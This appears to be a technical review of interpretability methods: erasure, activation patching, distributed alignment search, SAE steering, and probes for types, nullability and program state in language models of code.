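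The phrase results are more convincing because INLP removed few directions. The probe's accuracy on phrase starts was 85%, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, so the information was clearly there. But BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

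*LEACE* repeated the experiment with coarse parts of speech, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers. This is better evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a property, because removing so few dimensions leaves fewer other explanations.

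### Collateral damage and backup pathways

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared all three methods on BERT's last layer. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, then accuracy after the same number of random projections.

| Method | Syntactic relations | Parts of speech, fine-grained | Parts of speech, coarse |
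|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, random projections did more damage than INLP. INLP used 779 and 765 projections in those cases, which is enough to destroy almost any information in 768 dimensions, so this doesn't mean that BERT ignores syntax. Mean projection and LEACE used at most 45, and always did more damage than random projections. The damage was also selective. With mean projection, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

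In another control, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, researchers restore the erased property by attaching the correct labels to the erased activations and retraining the final step. If erasure removed only that property, performance should recover. For syntactic relations, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. They recommend always running these controls, because mean projection can still go wrong if a few extreme activations shift a class average.

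Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured collateral damage directly. They changed BERT's internal record of whether a subject was singular or plural, such as "boy" in "the boy with the keys locks the door", and checked the result with separately trained probes. One score, completeness, measures how closely the probe's output for the subject matches the intended value. If they try to write "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. A second score measures how little the intervention changes the probe's output for another property, here the grammatical number of "keys". No method did well on both scores in every layer, but overwriting singular with plural was far more reliable than erasing number altogether. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.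 Its new overwriting method achieved full completeness, although an older method did less collateral damage in one test.

Erasure can also miss a property that the model uses. Later layers may recompute the property from other tokens, or normally inactive components may take over, as McGrath and colleagues observed in large language models. *LEACE* therefore also erased part of speech from the input to every layer. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24, so that method alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

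### Patching an activation or a direction

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out which components supply the answer, researchers save one component's activation and insert it at the same place while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

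A whole activation carries many properties at once, though. If researchers patch the activation for `n` from a program with `n = "7"` into one with `n = 7`, and the model prints 77, the activation could have carried the type, the presence of quotation marks, or both. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction v of length 1:

h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v) v

Run B keeps its own activation except along v, where it takes the value from run A. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that patching along it produces the outputs that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The share of patches that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. There are usually too many input pairs to test, so researchers estimate this accuracy from random samples (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

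### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't normally use it. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third activation, h₃, carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with x but has a weight of zero. The second is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is always zero.

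Patching along h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions, changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) instead, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected activation differs between the runs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant direction. Both patches produce the same output, but only h₃ carries x to the output when nobody intervenes.

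Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name with little help from the MLPs, but DAS found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the preference by 8%. The direction's effect fell to 13.5% without its disconnected component, which lies in the nullspace and does nothing by itself, so most of the effect relied on that component. In contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reverses it, and by 127.5% without the disconnected component.

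Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the nullspace component would also reject sound directions. In the copying network, removing it from the direction for h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. The illusory direction leaves the same rescaled vector, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network, but it doesn't reject the sound one.

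Their objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while DAS reached about 85% in some of their own work, so they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half still matters. Both groups accept that the MLP direction isn't where GPT-2 stores the position of the names, but they disagree about whether a careful user of DAS would have thought it was.

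### Why several explanations can fit

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the same computation in a network can have several valid descriptions. For example, x − x + x copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept part of this argument. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer in the copying network, the illusory direction takes over the role of h₃, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of axes. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which makes one description more natural than the other.

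More flexible methods make this problem worse. DAS uses a linear map between activations and the variables of an algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Perfect interchange accuracy would then be weak evidence about how the model works.

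The training examples can also leave several explanations open. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction fits the trivial algorithm "give the answer from the other run". A direction trained only on `n = 7` and `n = "7"` could encode either the type or the quotation marks. Researchers would have to patch from `n = str(7)` to distinguish them.

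### Activations the model never produces

Patching can also create combinations of activation values that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations filling a circle of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the circle. They found such unnatural activations with patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders. An unnatural activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

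In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. They then trained DAS on the altered models in a task where the answer was "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathway. Two common measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones failed to detect patches that worked through the wrong mechanism. Their AUROC was 0.21–0.46 on this task, which means that these patches tended to look more natural than the others.

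In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, so ordinary patching may be safer than the planted pathways suggest. But when Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes. They also found a possible case that occurred naturally in Qwen2.5-7B. When they kept DAS from using the strongest directions in a grammar task, about 30% of its few successes relied on abnormal activity.

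### Features that detect and features that act

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a vector to an activation, h + αv, as researchers do with directions for variable types and for truth. Steering with an SAE raises the activation of one feature instead. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) set it to

aᵢ + s × a_max

where a_max is the largest feature activation in the prompt and s is the strength. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

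To tell them apart, they convert a feature's decoder vector into scores for every token and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more the model favours a listed token after the neutral opening "In my experience," when the feature is amplified. Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

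One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and a higher strength made the model repeat "hair". The passages where a feature fires are therefore a poor guide to how steering with it will change the output.

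Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores makes steering two to three times better on a standard benchmark, but this compares their results with previously published ones. In their own runs, the score rose less, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

Both scores depend on a fixed list of tokens, so they are less useful for abstractions. A feature for "this variable is a string" would favour different tokens in different programs, so it could score near zero on both even if it represented the variable's type. In the middle layers, most features scored low on both.

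### Controls for an ablation

A convincing ablation needs a comparison with a random change that moves the activations by the same distance. Matching the number of directions removed, as Elazar and colleagues did, is not enough. Class averages often differ along directions in which activations vary a lot, so removing those directions moves an activation further than removing the same number of random ones.

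The intervention should also leave performance on an unrelated task intact. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, so that a linear probe could do no better than guess it. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. After erasing the type of `n`, researchers could check whether the model still closes brackets correctly and recalls the names of other variables.

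Finally, researchers should vary the strength of the intervention and plot the effect as a dose-response curve. Testing a single strength can be misleading because features require different strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried strengths from 100 to 575 for each SAE feature. They chose the best strength for each one and selected features using labelled data and the output score. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not to those of prompting the model.

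The first four-point example shows how such a curve could look for types. Let class A be integers and class B strings. Subtracting t × (1, −1) from the integer at (3, 1) moves it to (2, 2) at t = 1, which erases its type, and to (1, 3) at t = 2, which is a string. Beyond that, it leaves the range of the examples. If the model uses this direction for type, the probability of 14 after `print(n * 2)` should fall as t rises from 0 to 2, and the probability of 77 should rise. A random change of the same size should not have this effect, and bracket matching should stay accurate throughout.

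## Types in models of code

A type is a category of values, such as integers, strings or lists, that determines which operations a program can perform on a value and what they do. For example, Python can multiply a string by 2, but it stops with an error if a program tries to add 1 to a string. A type checker looks for such errors without running the program, by working out the type of each expression and reporting conflicts. Java makes programmers declare types, and its compiler rejects programs that fail the check. In Python, type annotations such as the `int` in `n: int = 7` are optional, and *An Enumerative Embedding of the Python Type System in ACL2s* (2025) notes that Python itself does not check them. Programmers can check them with separate tools such as mypy.

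Types make a good test case for hidden abstractions because a type checker can label the variables in thousands of programs, and researchers can change a variable's name everywhere it occurs without changing its type. The labels are imperfect because Python's type checkers accept some programs that contain type errors and reject some that don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating programs whose types they already know.

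Early probing studies found that models of code represent some properties of programs better than others. Troshin and Chirkova's *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (2022) found that the models' activations contain information about syntax and identifiers, but may not show whether two programs do the same thing. According to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Anjan Karmakar and Romain Robbes found that models capture the validity of types more readily than cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Models break typing rules when they write code, and Gorgone and Carcassi cite a finding that type errors cause nearly 94% of the compilation errors in model-generated TypeScript programs.

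### The same programs in Java and Python

For *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with annotations and Python without. The three sets implement the same programs, but with different random names and values. Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them, with a gap in the function's name. A simple unannotated example is:

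```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The answer is `f_a`, because `n` is an integer and an integer has no length. In the prompt, the text that follows the gap comes before the marker where the model fills the gap, so the model has already processed the argument when it reaches the marker. Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on each layer's activation at this marker in SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). Each probe predicts the type of the argument `n`, the type of the result `y`, or which of the two functions belongs in the gap. There are eight types: integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point), strings, Booleans (true or false), and lists of each.

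The table shows the selectivity of the best layer when the training and test programs have the same form. The control probes score at about chance, so the highest possible selectivity is about 87.5 for types and 50 for functions.

| Model and property | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, argument type | 87 | 86 | 84 |
| CodeLlama, result type | 91 | 83 | 44 |
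| CodeLlama, function | 50 | 47 | 12 |
| SantaCoder, argument type | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| SantaCoder, result type | 83 | 79 | 40 |
| SantaCoder, function | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The score of 91 is above the nominal maximum, which is possible only if the control probe did worse than chance. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

The scores for Java and annotated Python are weak evidence of type inference, because the programs state the types. In Java, the line with the gap might begin `int y =`, which gives the result type, and a model could choose the function by matching the `int` in `int n` to the `int` in a function's definition. Unannotated Python is a better test, and there the probes predict the argument's type about 97% of the time but choose the right function only 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder.

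The result-type scores in unannotated Python look better than they are. They correspond to accuracies of about 56% and 52%, far above the 12.5% that guessing among eight types would give. But suppose a probe could tell what each function returns and not which one the program calls. If it picked the right function with probability p, and the wrong function happened to return the right type one time in eight, its accuracy would be

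p + (1 − p)/8

which is 56% when p is one half. The activations may therefore contain the return types of both functions without any record of which one applies to `n`. Gorgone and Carcassi included this task to see whether the model's activations encode the outcome of applying a function, and in unannotated code the scores do not require that.

### What literal values could explain

In the example above, the program assigns `30328` to `n`. A value written out in the code like this is a literal, and its form reveals its type. Integers consist of digits, floats have a decimal point, strings have quotation marks, and lists have brackets. Randomising the values doesn't hide these differences, because a random integer still looks like an integer. A probe that detected only the form of the literal could therefore predict the argument's type very well, and the control with random labels would not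 reveal this.

The probes also transfer between languages. Those trained on arguments in unannotated Python reach a selectivity of 73 on Java for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, or accuracies of about 85% and 60%. This rules out cues that exist only in Python, but `7` and `"7"` look the same in both languages. Lists are a better test because `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. SantaCoder's probes still separate most types on Java, including most of the list types, while CodeLlama's predict an integer too often. However, list elements look much the same in both languages, so a probe that only detects literals could still partly succeed.

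The probes for the result type gave a stronger result. When Gorgone and Carcassi trained them on unannotated Python and tested them on annotated Python, selectivity rose from 44 to 74 for CodeLlama and from 40 to 54 for SantaCoder. The probes cannot have learned to detect annotations, because their training programs had none. The two sets contain the same functions, so the improvement must come from what the annotations add. This suggests that the word `int` in an annotation moves the activation in much the same direction as an integer type inferred from the code, as one would expect if the model has an abstraction for the type. Transfer in the other direction, from explicit types to unannotated code, was much worse. Probes trained on results in Java scored only 4 and 15 on unannotated Python, perhaps because little type information reaches the marker without an annotation.

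The position of the probe also suggests that the models represent types. The activation comes from the marker, not from the literal or from `n`, so attention must have carried information about the argument's type to the place where the model chooses a function. That information could still be a record of quotation marks and decimal points rather than a representation of type. The probe worked best on layers in the middle of the networks or somewhat later.

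Programs in which the literal's form and the variable's type disagree, such as `n = str(7)`, would help show whether activations encode the type or only the form of the literal. A harder test would pass the result of one function to another, so that no literal of the right type appears near the call. Researchers could also use the literal's form as the baseline in conditional probing and measure what the activation adds.

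### Misleading names

Gorgone and Carcassi also made a version of each test set in which the names contradict the types. An integer might be named `var_float`, and a function that returns a string might be named `f_bool`. They chose the false type at random from the seven wrong ones. For probes trained and tested on unannotated Python, selectivity on the argument's type fell from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama. It also fell by 17 and 21 points in annotated Python, even though the correct type is written in the program.

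The probes were trained on programs with random names, so relying on names would not have helped them learn. The misleading names must therefore have changed the activations. But these names also differ in form from the old ones, and any unfamiliar name could have caused part of the drop. Testing neutral names such as `var_green` would have shown how large that part was.

Misleading names seem to blur the boundaries between similar types more than they impose the type in the name. With false names, SantaCoder's probes more often misclassified integers as floats, CodeLlama's more often misclassified floats as integers, and both confused different kinds of list with one another. Strings stayed fairly stable. If the false names had simply replaced the types, the errors would have been spread evenly over the seven wrong types.

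This weakness in the activations need not lead to wrong answers. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, selected 317 variables from real Python projects whose types follow from nearby code. They removed annotations and other direct statements of the type, then asked three models to choose each variable's type from 15 options. With the original names, the models were right 83–91% of the time. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder, or with the real name of a variable of another type, changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

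Misleading names greatly reduced accuracy in other tasks. When GPT-3.5-turbo had to choose which of two descriptions fitted a piece of code, replacing the code's names with names from the program that matched the wrong description cut its accuracy from 93% to 52%. Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the code near a variable settles the answer. Their type test changed only one name per program and used larger models than *TypeProbe*, so its result doesn't conflict with *TypeProbe*'s. Resistance to misleading names also doesn't show that a model tracks types. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose variables whose types follow from cues such as literals and operations, so a model that ignored names and looked only at quotation marks would get many of them right.

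### Steering a model back to the right type

Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that probing cannot show whether a model uses type information. Lucchetti and Guha (2025) instead intervened on the activations in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. The models they studied fill in a missing type annotation, such as the type of `s` in `def is_palindrome(s: ___)`. The programs come from public code that passes a type checker, written in Python or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Annotations are optional in both languages.

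Lucchetti and Guha began with programs for which the model gave the right type, and made small random edits until it gave a wrong one. Each edit renamed a function's argument, deleted another annotation, renamed a type the programmer had defined, or gave a built-in type a new name. None of these edits changes the right answer. In one 70-line program, the model correctly predicted that the argument `config` was a `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values. After the argument was renamed `__tmp0`, the model answered `Repository`, a type that does not exist. The program contained a class called `RepositoryBackend`, so the model may have taken its answer from part of that name.

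Write p⁺ for the original program, p⁻ for the edited one and A_ℓ(p) for the activation at layer ℓ, just before the model writes the type. The steering vector is the average difference over a set D of such pairs:

v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ (A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻))

The vector v_ℓ is a mass-mean direction between programs that the model gets right and programs that it gets wrong, rather than between two types. Lucchetti and Guha added v_ℓ to the activations for new edited programs, usually in five adjacent layers. The model had failed on all of these programs, so its accuracy without steering was zero.

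The first version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for two sizes of StarCoderBase, a model of code. The table shows how many wrong answers the 1-billion-parameter model corrected with the steering vector and with a random vector.

| Edits | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
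| Annotations removed | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Variables renamed | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All kinds of edit | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

The published version covers five models and uses test sets of 100 programs, in which each type is the correct answer at most four times. It reports that steering corrected up to 80% of the errors in TypeScript when the edits renamed types, and 50–60% with all kinds of edit. The large effect for renamed types therefore does not depend on one small model or on a few common types.

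The effect of steering is weakest for renamed variables, the most direct test of whether the model relies on names. In TypeScript, the steering vector corrected only 3 percentage points more errors than a random vector. The difference was clearer in the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, but steering still corrected only 26% of its errors, compared with 9% for a random vector. Random vectors may succeed so often because the editing of each test program stopped at the model's first wrong answer. In many programs, the right type was probably a close second, and a small disturbance could restore it.

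Vectors computed from one language also corrected errors in the other. With renamed types, a TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the errors in Python, compared with 90% for a Python vector, and a Python vector corrected 77% in TypeScript, compared with 75% for a TypeScript vector. Transfer was poorer with all kinds of edit, where the other language's vector corrected 27% of errors instead of 36% in Python, and 34% instead of 51% in TypeScript. For renamed variables, the Python vector corrected 20% of the TypeScript errors, fewer than the random vector did.

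### Restored types or a restored task

Lucchetti and Guha argue that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the edited programs fail to activate and the steering vector reactivates. The vector cannot specify which type is right, because the same vector restores `str` in one program and `dict` in another. Lucchetti and Guha make this point explicitly in the 2024 version, and suggest that the edits keep the model from identifying its task as type prediction. On this reading, the vector restores the task of predicting a type, while the type itself is determined by the program.

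If that is correct, the experiment still shows that many of the edited programs contain enough information for the model to find the right answer, and that the model can use this information once the task is clear. But the model might find the answer without representing types.

The model might have memorized the answer. Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models were trained on the original programs. The vector points from these programs to altered copies that were probably not in the training data, so adding it could make the model treat an altered copy as the original and reproduce the memorized annotation. Testing on programs written after the model was trained would rule this out.

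A wrong answer can still pass the type checker if it is vague, such as `any`, which TypeScript accepts for every value, or `dict` where the programmer wrote `Config`. In the published paper, steering worked less well where more of the wrong answers were of this kind (a correlation of −0.69). This makes pure recall less likely, because recall should restore `Config` as easily as any other annotation. However, the correlation is across 70 combinations of model, language and kind of edit, not individual programs. Removing annotations may produce both vaguer answers and errors that are harder to correct.

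Alternatively, the vector might simply make the model less likely to repeat the odd new names, such as `Type0`, that appear in the program when the edits rename types. If the model's mistakes often consist of repeating these names, such a vector would correct many errors without involving types. This would fit the high recovery for renamed types and the low recovery for renamed variables. It would not explain why steering corrected 48% of the Python errors after Lucchetti and Guha removed annotations, compared with 20% for a random vector, since removing annotations introduces no new names.

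Testing whether a model represents types requires a different vector. Researchers could average the activations before annotations where the answer is `str`, subtract the average where it is `int`, and add the resulting vector to the activations for a program in which `int` is correct. If the model then wrote `str`, the vector would at least control the word in the annotation. To show that it controls the type, researchers would also need to find that adding it affects predictions about code without annotations. After `n = 7`, for example, the model should predict that `print(n * 2)` prints `77`, as if `n` were a string.

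### Variables that may be None

Some properties of a variable depend on the path its value takes through the program. In Python, a function that searches a list might return a number if it finds one and the special value `None` if it does not. A variable that may hold `None` is nullable, and a program that adds 1 to it without checking may crash. Other languages have other ways to represent a missing value, such as null pointers in C and option types in Rust.

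Nullability can change from one line to the next while the name stays the same:

```
x = find(items)
if x is not None:
    print(x + 1)
print(x)
```

`x` cannot be `None` inside the `if` block, but it can be on the last line. A type checker therefore gives the two occurrences different labels although they share a name and an assignment, so a probe that memorised one label per variable would get one of them wrong. A probe could still rely on the words `is not None` just above, so a good test would put the check further away.

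In *How Language Models Understand Nullability*, a post for dmodel, Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025) applied interpretability to nullability, a property that program analysis can extract. They studied Pythia, a family of language models that comes in many sizes and has public checkpoints from different stages of training. They also introduced 15 short programs that a model can continue sensibly only if it tracks where `None` may occur. The models learned to satisfy many of the type checker's requirements within a small stretch of code before they could follow nullability across a whole program.

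Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern trained probes on labels from a type checker to predict from a model's activations whether a variable is nullable where the program uses it. They found that an internal representation of nullability develops as models become larger and train for longer. Comparing checkpoints serves a similar purpose to comparing a trained model with an untrained one. But longer training also teaches a model which names and phrases tend to accompany `None`, so the trend doesn't show whether the probes detect nullability or just these cues.

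A loop over a list can help to distinguish a model that tracks types from one that relies on names and familiar patterns. If the list may contain `None`, the loop variable may also be `None`, even if neither its name nor the surrounding words show this. The test needs random names, since `for user in users` gives the model a familiar pattern to follow.

*TypeProbe* suggests that these loops could be difficult. In unannotated Python, its probes often correctly classified a variable as a list but predicted the wrong type for its elements. In a loop, the model likewise has to carry a property of the elements through the list that contains them.

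Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern use their probe to colour each variable in a program according to whether the model's activations mark it as nullable. This display could help test whether the model uses that information when it writes code. If the activations marked a nullable variable as safe and the model then left out the check for `None`, the error in its code would match the error in its activations. Researchers could then move the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model added the check without changing the rest of its code.

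## Program state in models of code

A program's state consists of the values of its variables, or of the world it simulates, at one point in its execution. Its execution trace for a given input is the sequence of states it passes through. A variable's type often stays the same throughout a program, but its value can change with every line. For example, over the lines `n = 7`, `n = n * 2` and `n = n + 1`, `n` remains an integer while its value goes from 7 to 14 to 15, and neither 14 nor 15 appears in the code.

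Suppose a robot on a grid faces north, with nothing in its way, and runs the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. If we count squares east and north of the start, the robot goes from (0, 0) facing north to (0, 1) facing north, then (0, 1) facing east, then (1, 1) facing east.

Abstract interpretation follows a program by running it on simplified states. For example, we can replace every integer with its sign. A negative number times a positive one is always negative, so the signs of two numbers are enough to determine the sign of their product. The simplified result must never contradict the full execution, but it can be imprecise, since signs alone don't determine the sign of the sum of a negative and a positive number. For the robot, we could keep the position and direction and ignore any objects it picks up. Researchers who probe a model for position and direction are therefore testing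 whether its activations follow an abstract interpretation of the program rather than its full execution.

Some models are trained to write out execution traces. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict the state of a Python function after the next line. The model predicted the next line correctly 53.8% of the time, but the whole state only 10.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on traces from about 300,000 functions, it got 96.3% of the states right, though part of the improvement may come from learning the format of the answer. Because the fine-tuned model was trained on many states written as text, it would be less surprising to find that it represents states internally than to find this in a model that was never trained on them.

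### The Othello board

Experiments on program state build on earlier work with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token gives only the square of a move, not the disc's colour or which discs are flipped. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

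MLP probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, while the error on an untrained copy never fell below 25%. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, which is evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

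Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the discs were labelled by colour. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and linear probes can detect this. The current player's discs are black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a probe for colour has to combine the disc's owner with whether the move is odd or even. No single direction can do this, as in the earlier example with quotation marks and conversion functions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of model on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared their representations with one another. It presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

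### Programs without their intermediate states

Jin and Rinard asked a similar question about programs. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`. It has no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example contains the five input grids, the five output grids and then the program. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token in these examples. The examples show where the robot starts and ends, but never the states in between.

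For the test, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned every input into its output. Its success rate was about 10% for the first half of training, reached 25% three quarters of the way through, and ended at 92.4%. Knowing the intermediate states would help with this task, because the right next command depends on where the robot is now and where it must end up.

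Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activations over all layers as it wrote programs, and trained probes on these averages to predict three features of the robot's state: its position relative to the start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. They combined the three accuracies into one score, their geometric mean. For the current state, meaning the state after the command the model was about to write, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a one-layer MLP 79.1% and a two-layer MLP 82.3%.

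Every probe's accuracy on obstacles stayed between 73% and 81% regardless of the number of commands, perhaps because the robot usually faces no obstacle and a constant answer would do nearly as well. Position is more informative. The two-layer probe identified the robot's position 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five, as one would expect from a step-by-step simulation in which errors accumulate.

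The results for short programs also help test whether the model is only recalling grids from its training data. Every output grid in training came after at least six commands, so Jin and Rinard argue that the model had to infer the states after one to five commands. This does not rule out recall entirely, because a six-command program with a left turn immediately followed by a right turn has the same effect as a four-command program. But recall would have to be very flexible to explain the results.

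### Giving the commands new meanings

The activations might contain only the input grids and a list of the commands so far. A probe could then learn from its training labels what each command does, and compute the state on its own. Random labels can't test this possibility, because even a probe that could run programs would fail to predict them.

Jin and Rinard therefore kept the model, the programs and the activations, but changed what the commands do. They ran the programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the same activations. If the activations contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the real ones, whereas if they contain the real state, the new states should be harder to predict.

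| Command | With left and right swapped | With all commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |

With the original command meanings, the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move` takes the robot to (1, 1) facing east. With left and right swapped, the robot ends at (−1, 1) facing west. With all commands reassigned, it turns left, moves and turns left again, ending at (−1, 0) facing south. The next table shows how many points the probes lost on the current state.

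| Probe | Accuracy with the real meanings | Drop with left and right swapped | Drop with all commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The drops are small compared with the accuracies. Even with every command reassigned, the two-layer probe was still 76% accurate about a world the model had never encountered, so most of its original 82.3% accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks the state.

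A small drop is unsurprising when left and right are swapped, because the robot's new path mirrors the real one unless an obstacle intervenes. A probe that can read the real state can therefore almost reconstruct the new one. The full reassignment, by contrast, leaves more to keep track of. In real Karel, two of the five commands leave the robot's position and direction unchanged, but after the reassignment all five turn or move it. A probe working from a plain list of commands would probably do worse too.

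The timing of the drops is better evidence. For both new sets of meanings, the one-layer probe's drop grew over the second half of training, in step with the share of correct programs the model wrote. The difficulty of the new rules stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the growth by itself.

### States that lie ahead

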